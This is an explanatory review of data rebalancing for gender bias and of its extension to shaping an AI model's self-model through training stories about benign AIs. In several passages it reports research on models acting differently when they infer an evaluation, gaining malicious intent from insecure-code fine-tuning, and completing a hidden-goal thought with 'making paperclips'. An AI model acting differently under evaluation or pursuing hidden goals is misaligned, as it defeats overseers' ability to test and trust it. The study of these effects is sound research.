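# What debiasing by data rebalancing teaches about changing an AI model's picture of itself

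## Data rebalancing and an AI model's picture of itself

Data rebalancing means changing a language model's training text to change what the model learns. For about a decade, researchers have used it mainly against gender and racial bias. They swap "he" and "she" in the text, even out how often women and men appear in each occupation, or delete words that reveal a person's group. AI developers have lately applied the same method to text about AI. They write stories and documents about AIs that behave well, train a model on them, and hope the resulting assistant will behave more like those AIs.

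### How a model picks up associations

Given the start of a sentence, a language model assigns a probability to every word that might come next. Training adjusts the model's parameters (billions of numbers in current systems) to raise the probability of the word that did come next. Suppose "she" follows "The nurse said" nine times as often as "he" does in the training text. A model that predicts this text well will give "she" about nine times the probability of "he". It learns this ratio because the ratio helps with prediction, without anyone having to write down that nurses are women. In *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018) found that gender bias in their neural networks grew as the prediction error fell.

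In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) tested whether patterns in training text cause a model's bias or only correlate with it, by rerunning part of the model's training. They used OLMo 2, whose makers publish its training text and intermediate versions. They took an early version, found the documents in the next stretch of training text that mention professions on which the model showed bias, changed the stereotypical pronouns in them to the opposite ones, and trained over that stretch again. They measured bias with WinoBias, a set of sentence pairs like "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design", in which the model has to pick the person the pronoun refers to. Bias is the gap in accuracy between pronouns that fit the stereotype of the profession and pronouns that go against it. The gap shrank in both the 1-billion-parameter and the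 7-billion-parameter model, for stereotypically male and stereotypically female professions. So the pronouns that appear alongside a profession in the training text do cause some of the bias. They probably don't cause all of it, since Nadkarni and colleagues expect other causes too, and their edit covered only a short stretch of training.

Models can also associate gender with things that are merely near a person. In *Guilt by Association*, Chen, West and Gonen (2026) gave nine models, most of them small open ones, sentences like "Someone walked past a cosmetics store" and asked for the person's likely gender. When the scene merely included a stereotypically feminine thing, the share of "female" answers rose from 14.2% to 34.8%. Across all the concepts tested, a thing in the background had 73% of the effect of a thing the person engaged with. Editing only the sentences that say what women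 and men do may well miss such associations.

Developers train a model in three stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict general text such as web pages, books and code, and this stage uses nearly all of the data. Midtraining continues this prediction on a smaller selection of text; *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) treats it as the closing phase of pretraining. Post-training then teaches desired behaviour through example conversations, people's preferences between answers, or reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that succeed at a task. The model normally acquires a settled role as an assistant during post-training. Developers can rebalance the data at any of these stages, and a later stage can undo what an earlier one taught.

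### Ways of changing the text

Take the sentence "The nurse said she had studied at a women's college." Five operations fall under data rebalancing, and each treats it differently.

| Operation | What researchers do | What becomes of the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping (counterfactual data augmentation) | Keep each text and add a copy that exchanges the words for one group for those of another | It stays, and the corpus gains "The nurse said he had studied at a men's college." |
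| Resampling | Drop or repeat examples until each group is equally common, for instance within each occupation | It may drop out, as one "she" too many among the nurses |
| Scrubbing | Delete names, pronouns and other words that reveal a person's group | "The nurse said had studied at a women's college." |
| Filtering | Remove whole documents that a classifier or a word list flags | It goes if it stands on a page that, say, mocks male nurses |
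| Adding | Write or collect new text and mix it in | It stays, and gets company: "The nurse hung up his coat." |

Lu and colleagues, who named the swapping method, also defined it formally. If $D$ is a set of texts $x$ with correct answers $y$, and $c$ is the function that swaps the gendered words, the new training set is $D \cup \{(c(x), y) : (x,y) \in D\}$. The answer $y$ stays the same in both copies, so gender no longer helps predict it. Swapping is harder in real text, because "her" has to become "him" in some sentences and "his" in others, and the "Queen" in "Queen Elizabeth" should not be swapped at all.

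The scrubbed sentence in the table is ungrammatical because scrubbing simply deletes words. *Bias in Bios* (2019), a study of programs that guess people's occupations from their biographies, removed first names, the pronouns from "he" to "herself", and "Mr", "Mrs" and "Ms". Removing only those words leaves phrases like "women's college" in the text. Such a phrase is a proxy, a feature that indirectly reveals group membership, and a model can still use it.

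Researchers use two kinds of bias measure to check whether these methods work. Internal measures ("intrinsic" in the literature) use a model's representations, which are the lists of numbers that stand for words inside it, or the probabilities it gives to words. The usual one for older systems, the Word Embedding Association Test, checks, for example, whether the representations of career words are closer to those of male words than to those of female words. Behavioural measures ("extrinsic") use what the model does on a task. A hiring program that turns away more qualified women than qualified men is biased by this kind of measure, whatever its representations look like.

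Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, raised and lowered the bias of word representations, partly by resampling the text, and compared it with the bias in applications across hundreds of trained models. In most conditions they found no correlation or a negative one. The systems were simple by today's standards, and *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) describes the later evidence on language models as mixed.

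*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) compared how strongly eight recent models associate surnames with social status and how they treat applicants with those surnames. Each model spread 100 probability points over the schools and universities that a person with a given Chilean surname might have attended. This method asks the model directly instead of looking inside it, so it is an internal measure only in a loose sense. Seven of the eight models gave high-status institutions clearly more points for upper-class surnames than for common ones, by between 7 and 62 points. The same models then scored applicants for jobs, fellowships and similar opportunities, with only the name changed between otherwise identical records. Gemini 3.6 Flash, which had the 62-point gap, showed essentially no difference in its decisions. Across the models, the strength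 of the association did not reliably predict unequal treatment, though eight models allow only a rough estimate.

### The self-model

A model learns from text what AIs are like. Its self-model is what it has learned about what it is and how it tends to act, which shows in its self-descriptions and conduct. The term implies nothing about consciousness. Plain statements can contribute to a self-model. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the claim that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they then had the model respond as Pangolin, it wrote in German, although it had been given no demonstrations of this. In a later experiment, Hua and colleagues trained a model on documents that described that same model as adding type hints (notes on what kind of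 data a variable holds) to its Python code only during evaluations. Afterwards, the model added them when the prompt mentioned or implied an evaluation.

Developers have practical reasons to care, because an assistant that sends email and runs code will meet situations that post-training didn't cover. Minder and colleagues argue that its character is by default a patchwork of voices from the pretraining text, with a thin layer of values on top. Later fine-tuning can wear that layer away, and jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to drop its rules, still work on the best systems. *Anthropic’s focus on hyperstition*, a critical post, quotes a related worry from Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, that AIs might simply get a power-hungry personality from fiction or pretraining.

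In March 2025, Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, turned this sort of worry into a research programme in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, written as TurnTrout (2025). He proposed the hypothesis of self-fulfilling misalignment, that a model which learns to predict essays about powerful AIs with bad goals becomes more likely to adopt bad goals. Most of the candidate remedies are forms of rebalancing: filter such text out, add text about good AIs, or label the stories "good" and "bad" so that the model learns to keep them apart. Turner wanted to change only the training data, and added that people who are pessimistic about AI should go on saying so.

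Some readers were not persuaded by the post. Bronson Schoen pointed to its analysis of which training texts had most influenced a model's output about preferring to stay functional. The top text was a script with an AI named HAL 9000, but the second was a scene without any AI, in which an exhausted man waits for a snake to bite him. Schoen concluded that a model would understand self-preservation without any science fiction. Others argued that a capable enough system would discover deception for itself. Turner replied that what matters is whether training on "AIs deceive" makes a model deceive, and that the aim was never to keep it ignorant of deception. The surname experiment gives some support to this distinction, since a model there could also hold an association without acting on it. Turner still called the idea "pretty hypothetical" in *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*,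 an article on the news site Transformer. *Alignment Pretraining*, by Tice and colleagues, has since reported the first controlled pretraining test, and the results favour his view.

Why would text about other AIs change this one? The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, is an explicit answer. Pretraining, on their account, teaches a network to simulate a great many characters, or personas, because predicting a novel or a forum thread takes some grasp of who is speaking. Post-training then singles out one persona, the assistant, and refines it. Every training example counts as evidence about it: what sort of character would give this answer to this prompt? One can write the idea as Bayes' rule,

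$$P(\text{persona} \mid \text{examples}) \propto P(\text{examples} \mid \text{persona}) \times P(\text{persona}).$$

Post-training supplies the examples. The last factor comes from everything the model learned earlier. It corresponds to what researchers call the alignment prior, which is how likely a model is, before post-training, to act well or badly when it plays an AI assistant. Stories about good AIs are meant to change this factor.

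The account explains a surprising result. When researchers fine-tune a model to slip security holes into code, it also starts to express a wish to harm people. Someone who slips holes into code is more likely than most to be malicious, so the training gives malicious personas more weight. If the training prompts ask for insecure code, the same answers are no longer evidence of malice, and the broader effect goes away. Fiction also seems to influence which personas a model adopts. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 the opening words of a private thought about hiding a secret goal. The model filled in "making paperclips", a common goal in stories of AI takeover that post-training is unlikely to have rewarded.

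They therefore advise mixing stories of admirable AIs into the training text, which Anthropic has already done in midtraining. They especially want stories that show traits that fictional AIs rarely have, such as being at ease with getting switched off. But they say they are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the persona explains. If the underlying network has its own aims and is only acting out the persona, better stories might improve the persona without changing those aims.

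### Mass-produced stories

The Hyperstition project took the idea very literally. (A hyperstition is a story or prediction that helps make itself true.) Its founder, Aaron Silverbook, guessed in *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice* that a training set of a trillion words holds about a billion words of fiction about AI, and that the AI misbehaves in about 70% of it. A language model can write a 100,000-word book for a few dollars, so doubling the amount of fiction about good AIs would cost around $7,000. If his guesses are right, that would raise its share from 30% to about 46%. The project received a $5,000 grant.

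In November 2025 the project released 5,000 AI-written novels, described in *Silicon Morality Plays*. They retell existing plots because models that invent their own are bad at stopping at the right point. In one, Huckleberry Finn has a helpful AI companion who never turns evil. A second batch, based on a proposal by Turner, was meant to bypass existing AI stories rather than outweigh them. Its 40,000 short stories are about angelic beings who are unfailingly good to humanity and have a made-up name with no history. The research group Geodesic trained a model on these stories, then told it in its instructions that it was one of the beings. *Special Persona Training*, the project's second report, calls the results mildly positive. But stories seemed to have less effect than dense, repetitive statements that the beings are always good and that the model is one of them. The report is more pessimistic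 about fiction than the project was at the start.

Silverbook's approach, which is to count two kinds of text, find too much of one, and even them out, is familiar from work on gender bias. In that field the result was often superficial debiasing, a change that lowers a behavioural measure while the bias stays in the model's representations and can return. Stories about AIs might have an equally superficial effect. The evidence on debiasing comes from theory, experiments that measure the same bias a method targets, probes (small classifiers that read a property such as gender off a model's representations), tests of whether an early correction survives later training, and audits of chat models. The evidence on the stories comes from pretraining experiments, tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on their own models, and work on whether a model applies the stories to itself.

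## What theory says balanced data can and cannot remove

Swapping pronouns removes the correlation between pronouns and occupations. But text usually contains several cues to gender, and a model can learn to rely on the others once pronouns stop being useful. A small example with invented numbers shows how much bias can remain.

### Surgeons and nurses

Suppose a program reads short biographies and estimates how likely each person is to be a surgeon rather than a nurse. Half the people are surgeons and half are nurses, and 85% of the surgeons and 15% of the nurses are men. Each biography contains a pronoun, which always shows the person's gender, and a hobby, which is a proxy for gender. Each hobby is typical of either men or women, and it matches the person's gender 80% of the time. Surgeons and nurses of the same gender have the same mix of hobbies. Nothing else in the biographies helps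 with the estimate.

The best the program can do is to learn the share of surgeons among people with the same pronoun and the same kind of hobby. Before swapping, that share depends only on the pronoun:

$$P(\text{surgeon} \mid \text{he}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.85}{0.5 \times 0.85 + 0.5 \times 0.15} = 0.85$$

For "she" it is 15%. The hobby makes no difference, because it only hints at gender and the pronoun already gives the gender away.

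Now add a copy of every biography with the opposite pronoun and the same hobby and occupation. Every surgeon called "he" has a twin called "she", so the pronoun carries no information. The hobby still does:

$$P(\text{male hobby} \mid \text{surgeon}) = 0.85 \times 0.80 + 0.15 \times 0.20 = 0.71$$

$$P(\text{male hobby} \mid \text{nurse}) = 0.15 \times 0.80 + 0.85 \times 0.20 = 0.29$$

Since the occupations are equally common, 71% of the people with a male hobby are surgeons, compared with 29% of those with a female hobby. The best program now uses these figures. The last column of the table shows what it would do after resampling instead.

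| Biography | Chance of "surgeon" before | After swapping | After resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| "he", male hobby | 85% | 71% | 50% |
| "he", female hobby | 85% | 29% | 50% |
| "she", male hobby | 15% | 71% | 50% |
| "she", female hobby | 15% | 29% | 50% |

Changing the pronoun in a biography never changes the swapped program's estimate, so a test that changes only the pronoun would measure zero bias. Yet there is a 42-point gap between people with male and female hobbies.

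Swapping shrank the average gap between men and women from 70 points to about 25. Men now get 62.6% on average (0.80 × 71% + 0.20 × 29%) and women 37.4%. But a man with a female hobby has dropped from 85% to 29%, purely because of the hobby.

The example is harsh in that it gives the program no better evidence than the hobby. Suppose each biography also has a phrase about the person's work, and the phrase points to the right occupation 95% of the time, whatever the hobby. Among people whose phrase points to surgery, the program then gives those with a male hobby a 98% chance of being a surgeon and those with a female hobby an 89% chance, leaving a smaller gap of 9 points.

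Maughan, Ngong and Near (2022) describe the same problem with census records in *Prediction Sensitivity*. Their programs predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000, and they added a copy of each record with the sex switched. This made the programs score much better on standard measures of fairness between groups. But they warned that job category probably correlates with sex in these records, so a program could still discriminate by using it as a proxy. Probes also still find proxies in word representations, which are related to language models, after debiasing.

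### When balancing works

Resampling does better than swapping on the surgeons and nurses. With the numbers above, each male surgeon would count 0.59 times and each female surgeon 3.33 times, so that half the surgeons are women. The nurses would be reweighted to the same balance. Because hobbies follow gender, half of the people in each occupation would then have a male hobby, and hobbies would no longer help predict occupation. The program would give everyone a 50% chance of being a surgeon. That is fair but useless, because these biographies contained information about people's work only through gender.

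Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, worked out when this succeeds in general. Write $X$ for the text, $Y$ for the occupation and $Z$ for gender. If $P$ describes the original data, the balanced data follow

$$Q(X,Y,Z) = P(X,Y,Z)\,\frac{P(Y)\,P(Z)}{P(Y,Z)}.$$

The fraction is the weight that each person gets, and it makes $Y$ and $Z$ independent. Schrouff and colleagues then separate the parts of the text that have to do only with occupation from the parts that have to do with gender, including any that have to do with both. They prove that balancing works if the original data meet two conditions:

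- Among people of the same gender, the gendered parts of the text carry no information about occupation, or about the parts that have to do only with occupation.
- Among people in the same occupation, the parts that have to do only with occupation carry no information about gender.

"Works" means that the best predictor on the balanced data stays equally accurate however strongly gender and occupation are correlated, and that no other predictor does better across those cases. The hobby meets the condition on gendered text because surgeons and nurses of the same gender have the same hobbies. The two conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

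Schrouff and colleagues tried this on images of handwritten digits. A network had to tell small digits from large ones, and each image had a strip of red or blue noise across the top. The strip was red on 95% of the small digits and 10% of the large ones. A network trained on these images had only 38% accuracy on the group of images it handled worst. Training on balanced data raised this to 84%. A probe could read the colour almost perfectly from the first network's representations, but did no better than chance on the balanced network's. So when the conditions hold, balancing can keep an association out of a model's representations altogether.

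Balancing fails when a second cue also correlates with the answer. Schrouff and colleagues added a green cross whose position was related to the size of the digit, and balanced only the colours. On test images where neither colour nor cross position was linked to the digit, the network trained on this data got 65% right overall and 56% in its worst group. The cross breaks the condition on gendered text, because images of the same colour still differ in where the cross is, and its position predicts the digit.

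Balancing also fails when a single feature depends on both the answer and the group. Take equal numbers of male surgeons, female surgeons, male nurses and female nurses. Suppose that the biographies mention leadership for everyone except the female nurses, and that this is the program's only input. Two thirds of the people with a mention are surgeons, and none of those without one are. The best program therefore gives every man a two-thirds chance of being a surgeon. Only half of the women have the mention, so their average estimate is one third, half that of the men, even though the data are perfectly balanced. In the digit version of this problem, the network had essentially zero accuracy on its worst group.

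The effect of balancing also depends on the direction of cause. A biography mentions operations because the person is a surgeon, but readers rate a product review as helpful because of what it says. Schrouff and colleagues added artificial markers to Amazon reviews and made them correlate with the helpfulness ratings. Balancing nearly closed the gap between the markers, but accuracy was 57%, compared with 66% for a model trained on data that balanced only the ratings. A review that got a good rating despite carrying the unfavourable marker probably had good content. Such reviews are rare, so balancing gives them extra weight. This removes the link between marker and rating but creates one between the unfavourable marker and good content.

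Even on suitable data, a real model has to come close to the best predictor, and balancing can't guarantee that it will. The model's representations need to keep useful and unwanted features separable.

Balancing partly worked on real photographs. Schrouff and colleagues trained a network to detect blond hair in a collection of celebrity pictures, where about half of the women have it, compared with 7% of the men. Balancing raised accuracy in the worst group from 31% to 67%, still well below the overall 84%. A probe's accuracy at predicting perceived gender from the network's representations fell from 87% to 71%, where chance is 50%. Schrouff and colleagues suspect that other correlated features played a role. No single one stood out, but many small ones might add up.

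An obvious remedy is to balance the proxies as well, but researchers can only balance the proxies they have thought of and labelled. *CLIP the Bias* (2024) studied models that match images with text, and measured how far they favour "man" over "woman" for random pictures. Balancing reduced this preference whether or not it included proxies, and including them seemed to help most in models with large representations trained on a lot of data.

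### Features nobody edited

Adding edited copies has its own limitation, which *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) analysed using the opposite kind of edit from gender swapping. A gender swap changes a word and keeps the answer, whereas the people who edited this data made small changes that alter the answer. For example, one sentence might say that a lady's two children are eating pizza, and the model has to judge whether a second sentence follows from it. "The two children are eating something" follows, but the edited version, "The two children are drinking something", does not.

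A model learns from such pairs that verbs matter. The word "two" appears in both versions, with opposite answers, so it looks irrelevant. If a test sentence then says "three children", the model may miss the contradiction. Joshi and He show this in a simple linear model. When people edit all the features that truly determine the answer, the model learns to ignore misleading ones. When they edit only some, it also ignores the true features they left unedited, because it can't distinguish them from the misleading ones. In one version of this linear model, training on the augmented data gives worse results than training without augmentation whenever the edited features carry less than about 77% of the true signal, measured by its squared strength.

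Experiments on RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, broadly agreed with the theory. Models trained on edits that insert words reached 79% accuracy on tests with the same kind of edit, but only 55% on tests where the edit changed a negation. Training on ordinary unedited data gave 69% on those negation tests. With the amount of data held fixed, covering more kinds of edit improved accuracy on a different dataset. Editing could also strengthen an existing shortcut. People often changed an answer to "contradiction" by adding a "not", and models trained on their edits did worse on sentences that contain a negation but aren't contradictions.

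Gender swapping works the other way round. It makes the edited pronoun look irrelevant, while everything left unedited looks as informative as before. In the surgeon example, also changing each hobby to one typical of the other gender would have closed the gap, but whoever does the swapping has to know that hobbies are a proxy for gender.

Editors can go wrong even when they know which feature to change. In *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro (2022) imagine a program that should judge whether a review is helpful regardless of whether the reviewer liked the product. An editor sees a glowing review, assumes the reviewer liked the product, and writes a negative version. But the reviewer may have hated it and been sarcastic. In their example, a sarcastic reviewer who liked the product would have written a neutral review, which the editor never produces,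 so the program can go on treating neutral reviews differently. Mouli and colleagues prove that editing for only the most likely reading doesn't, in general, make a model ignore the unwanted feature, and they recommend covering all the likely readings.

### From a known bias to a hidden one

Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, built six datasets to test whether a model that loses one shortcut learns the task properly or finds another shortcut. Each dataset had a real task and two planted shortcuts. The researchers debiased a model against one shortcut and left the other hidden, as an unknown bias would be in practice. In one dataset, the model had to tell synonyms from antonyms. Changing "hate" to "love" or "like" gave away the answer, and so did whether two sentences began with the same phrase.

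Their main experiments changed the training procedure rather than the text. One method, reweighting, gives less weight to examples with the known shortcut, so it is closely related to resampling. The table shows its results on BERT, a language model from 2018. For the shortcuts, 50% means the model's answers don't follow the shortcut at all.

| Task | Follows targeted shortcut, before → after | Follows hidden shortcut, before → after | Accuracy without shortcuts, before → after |
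|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two numbers | 98.6% → 50.1% | 53.4% → 59.0% | 94.5% → 94.0% |
| Compare two sums | 97.8% → 49.9% | 60.6% → 90.4% | 83.0% → 80.1% |
| Check divisibility | 97.9% → 50.1% | 68.7% → 99.5% | 49.9% → 49.9% |
| Tell synonyms from antonyms | 90.2% → 48.6% | 75.0% → 99.9% | 67.6% → 67.1% |
| Follow "and" and "or" | 84.7% → 49.2% | 63.7% → 90.4% | 100.0% → 99.7% |
| Resolve pronouns by common sense | 92.4% → 47.4% | 72.7% → 100.0% | 50.2% → 51.1% |

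The model had moved to the hidden shortcut and was no better at the task, though the result would have looked like a complete success to anyone who measured only the targeted shortcut. On divisibility and common sense, which BERT couldn't do at all, it followed the hidden shortcut almost every time. Being able to do the task only partly prevented this. On "and" and "or", the model was almost perfect without shortcuts, but it still came to follow the hidden one much more.

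The results are more mixed than Ravichander and colleagues' claim that debiasing consistently had this effect. A second method raised reliance on the hidden shortcut in all six tasks, but a third, which makes the model less confident on biased examples, lowered it in three. When they added wrong answers to the synonym data, filtering out the biased examples led to more reliance on the hidden shortcut than any other method. The datasets are artificial. A newer model, DeBERTa, gave similar results.

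*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) later applied the same ideas to preference models, which score other models' answers and often give too much credit for surface features such as length and jargon. Training them on pairs in which the better answer is preferred to a worse one edited to add such a feature substantially reduced the excess credit for all five targeted features. The theory predicts that augmentation will succeed here, because the edits covered those features.

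In *COBA* (2025), Jin, Choi and colleagues try to avoid narrow edits by having a language model break a text into short statements, change some of them, and write a new text from the result. The method targets several biases at once. BERT models given further training on film reviews scored 58.6 and 59.7 on two tests of gender bias, where 50 is unbiased. Adding the rewritten texts lowered the scores to 51.4 and 52.0. Both tests are internal measures of a bias the method was designed to reduce. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that breaking texts up this way loses detail and may introduce new misleading patterns.

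## Experiments scored on the bias each method targets

Data rebalancing gets its best results when researchers test for exactly the bias they set out to remove. In these tests, swapping gendered words has often cut the measured bias by half or more, while the model stayed about as accurate. Most of this work dates from 2018 to 2024, used models far smaller than today's, and dealt with gender and occupations.

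### Swapping words in English

Lu and colleagues made a list of word pairs by hand, including obvious ones like "king" and "queen" and odder ones like "manager" and "manageress". Their program doubles the data by adding a copy of every text with these words swapped. When it swaps "her", it uses the part of speech to choose between "him" and "his". It doesn't swap a word, even a pronoun, if it refers to a person the text names. Texts about named people therefore keep their bias, so Hall Maudslay and colleagues later swapped first names as well.

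Lu and colleagues tried the method on two programs for coreference resolution, the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to. The test sentences followed patterns like "The doctor ran because he was late", with about 60 occupations. The programs give a score $s$ to the link between the pronoun and the occupation. If $O$ is the set of occupations and $T$ the set of sentence patterns, the bias is

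$$\frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{o \in O}\left|\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\big(s(t,o,\text{he}) - s(t,o,\text{she})\big)\right|.$$

Swapping reduced the bias score from 3.00 to 1.03 in one program and from 2.95 to 0.93 in the other. Accuracy on ordinary text barely changed, going from 67.2 to 67.4 and from 69.1 to 69.0.

They also trained a small language model and compared the probabilities of occupations after "He is a" and "She is a". The bias fell by 46%, and by 85% with a cruder swap that ignores names and grammar. Neither version made the model much worse at predicting text. The test itself uses the cruder swap to turn its "he" sentences into "she" sentences, so that swap's success isn't surprising. Lu and colleagues noted that one would expect training on it to remove the measured bias completely.

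The correction can go too far. Combining swapping with a method that edits a program's word representations after training shifted one of the coreference programs from favouring men to favouring women.

Swapping can also offset bias that comes from another part of training. Srivastava, Mardziel and colleagues (2024), in *De-amplifying Bias from Differential Privacy in Language Model Fine-tuning*, studied a technique that adds noise during training so that a model can't reveal any one person's data. With ordinary fine-tuning, DistilGPT2, a small language model, wrote slightly more toxic text after prompts about women than after prompts about men. Adding the noise made the difference three to five times as large. They argue that noise drowns out rare examples first, and that examples that go against a stereotype are rare. Swapping makes such examples as common as stereotypical ones, and it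 reduced the added bias.

### Languages with grammatical gender

Replacing single words fails in a language like Spanish. Changing only the noun in "el ingeniero experto" ("the skilled engineer") to its feminine form gives "el ingeniera experto", which is ungrammatical because the article and the adjective also have to change, to "la" and "experta".

Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, solved this with a model of grammatical agreement. Their program parses a sentence and changes the gender of one noun that refers to a person. It then has to decide which other words should follow. Let $m$ be one way of assigning genders to all the words. The model gives it the probability

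$$P(m) \propto \prod_{(i,j)} \phi_i(m_i)\,\psi(m_i, m_j),$$

where the product runs over pairs of words with a direct grammatical connection. The factor $\psi$ is large when the genders of two connected words agree as the grammar requires, and $\phi$ is larger when a word keeps its original gender. The most probable assignment therefore tends to change as few words as the grammar allows. Finally, another program writes the affected words in their new forms. About 90% of the forms were right in Spanish and 87% in Hebrew. The method had trouble with phrases like "an engineer and a writer", because it couldn't tell that both nouns meant the same person.

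Zmigrod and colleagues trained language models on a million Wikipedia sentences in each of Spanish, Hebrew, French and Italian, with and without the new copies. They measured stereotyping by the log ratio of the probabilities of phrases like "el ingeniero bueno" and "la ingeniera buena", the male and female versions of "the good engineer". With the copies, this measure shrank by a factor of 2.5 on average, ranging from 1.2 in Italian to 5.0 in Spanish. Replacing single words reduced stereotyping in only some of the languages and damaged the grammar. The Spanish model trained that way gave the ungrammatical "el ingeniera bueno" a higher probability than the correct "el ingeniero bueno".

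### Swapping during pretraining

Webster, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*, applied swapping to a much larger training run. They pretrained BERT and its smaller relative ALBERT from scratch on Wikipedia text and swapped copies of it, then compared them with the public versions. On each of their tests, a score of zero means no bias.

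| Test | What it measures | BERT, before → after | ALBERT, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence similarity | Whether "A nurse is walking" seems closer to "A woman is walking" than to "A man is walking" | 0.56 → 0.06 | 0.64 → 0.20 |
| Pronouns | Whether the model links "she" more readily to occupations with many women | 0.37 → 0.25 | 0.50 → 0.12 |
| Filling a gap after a gendered noun | How many of the model's words depend on gender after, say, "the poetess" | 1.0 → 0.1 | 0.0 → 0.1 |
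| Filling a gap after a first name | The same after, say, "Maria" | 3.4 → 3.1 | 3.1 → 3.7 |
| Real biographies | Whether the model recognises women's occupations better where women are common | 0.29 → 0.32 | 0.36 → 0.38 |

Accuracy stayed within about one percentage point. The bias scores improved a lot on sentence similarity and pronouns, but hardly at all on first names and biographies. Webster and colleagues noticed that the tests that improved a lot all use the same list of gendered words as the swap. The list has no first names. They also warned that the biographies contain wrong labels, so the biographies result deserves less weight.

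To see how far the effect spreads, the researchers further trained the public BERT on text in which they had replaced only first names beginning with A to M. When they chose the gender of each replacement at random, the gap-filling score for those names fell from 3.9 to 1.2. For names beginning with N to Z, it fell from 2.5 to 2.0. They found this second drop encouraging because it suggests that swapping weakens the link between a context and gender in general. But the score fell by about 70% for the names they had replaced and 20% for the others.

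Increasing dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, did better on names in BERT without using a word list. It lowered the first-name score from 3.4 to 0.7. However, it also lowered accuracy on pronouns from 93% to 88%, and in ALBERT it raised the first-name score.

Another way around the limits of a word list is to train a model on texts rewritten by people. Qian and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, collected 98,000 human rewrites that change which demographic group a text is about, and trained a model on them to produce more. Training other models on such rewrites made them fairer with little loss in performance.

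Balancing also works on captioned pictures. The method in *CLIP the Bias* evens out how often each group appears, both overall and alongside attributes such as occupation. Models trained on the balanced data tended to get better at classifying images but could get worse at retrieval, such as finding the right caption for a picture. Using cleaner data seemed to prevent the decline in retrieval. In one model trained on quality-filtered data, balancing raised retrieval from 86% to 87% and classification from 77% to 77.5%.

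### Faulty copies and useless ones

In *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation*, Tokpo and Calders (2023) looked at sentences produced with a widely used dictionary for swapping gendered words. "Memory received her Bachelor and Masters of Accountancy" became "Memory received his Spinster and Mistresses of Accountancy". The dictionary lacked "herself", so another altered biography described a man "teaching herself some Python".

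They built a generator to avoid such errors. One model finds the words that look out of place in the dictionary's output, and a second replaces them with more likely ones. A third discards any text whose apparent gender hasn't changed. The generator then learns from the pairs of original and corrected texts, with a penalty for failing to change the gender. It learned to handle some words and names that the dictionary lacks, but it also introduced new mistakes. In one biography, a woman's Bachelor of Nursing became a man's Master of Nursing.

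The generator's better sentences made surprisingly little difference to the bias. Tokpo and Calders trained classifiers on data in which they had deliberately strengthened the link between gender and the correct answer, then measured how much more often the classifiers recognised positive cases for one gender than for the other. On biographies, the gap was 10.5 percentage points without swapping, 4.5 with the dictionary and 4.3 with the generator. On online comments, where the task was to spot toxic ones, the dictionary did better, with a gap of 2.1 points compared with 3.9 for the generator. So a model can apparently learn to ignore "he" and "she" even from sentences that don't make much sense.

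Many swapped copies add nothing at all. "When will this show end" contains no gendered word, so its copy is identical. Zayed, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Learning on a Healthy Data Diet*, ranked copies by how much the swap changes a partly trained model's output:

$$\text{score}(x) = \lVert f(x) - f(c(x)) \rVert_2 ,$$

where $f$ is the model's output, $x$ the text and $c(x)$ its swapped copy. An insult that called someone "king of the Wikipedia Nazis" scored 0.36, and the sentence about the show scored zero. They trained on a random 30% to 50% of the originals and at most the top half of the copies. On three collections of sexist or toxic comments, with both BERT and RoBERTa, this made the models fairer than full swapping did, while a standard measure of accuracy fell by no more than 3%.

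They conclude that some examples are useless and that others are harmful because they reinforce stereotypes the model already has. The first conclusion is safe, but the evidence for the second is weaker, because they tried many mixtures and reported the one with the largest gain in fairness, while full swapping allows only one. Their fairness tests also checked whether the output changes when the gendered words change, which is very close to what the ranking measures.

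### Two kinds of fairness

A model can treat men and women equally by one definition of fairness and unequally by another. *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2024) compared two such definitions on a model that guesses occupations from biographies.

Statistical fairness requires equal results for real groups of people. If the program recognises 90% of the male surgeons, it should recognise 90% of the female surgeons. With $Y$ for the true occupation, $\hat{Y}$ for the guess and $G$ for gender, the gap for occupation $y$ is

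$$P(\hat{Y}=y \mid G=\text{female}, Y=y) - P(\hat{Y}=y \mid G=\text{male}, Y=y).$$

Causal fairness requires the same result for the same person after a change of gender. Researchers take each biography, write it once with female pronouns and titles and once with male ones, and compare the guesses:

$$P(\hat{Y}=y \mid do(G=\text{female}), Y=y) - P(\hat{Y}=y \mid do(G=\text{male}), Y=y).$$

The $do$ means that the researchers set the gender themselves by editing the text. Both gaps measure behaviour, but swapping trains a model on the same kind of pair that the causal gap uses. Most earlier studies of swapping had reported only causal measures, and Chen and colleagues found a single exception. Their own results for BERT combine the gaps for all 28 occupations into a root mean square, in percentage points.

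| Training data | Statistical gap | Causal gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 7.47 | 1.46 | 95.6% |
| Swapping | 6.49 | 0.14 | 95.7% |
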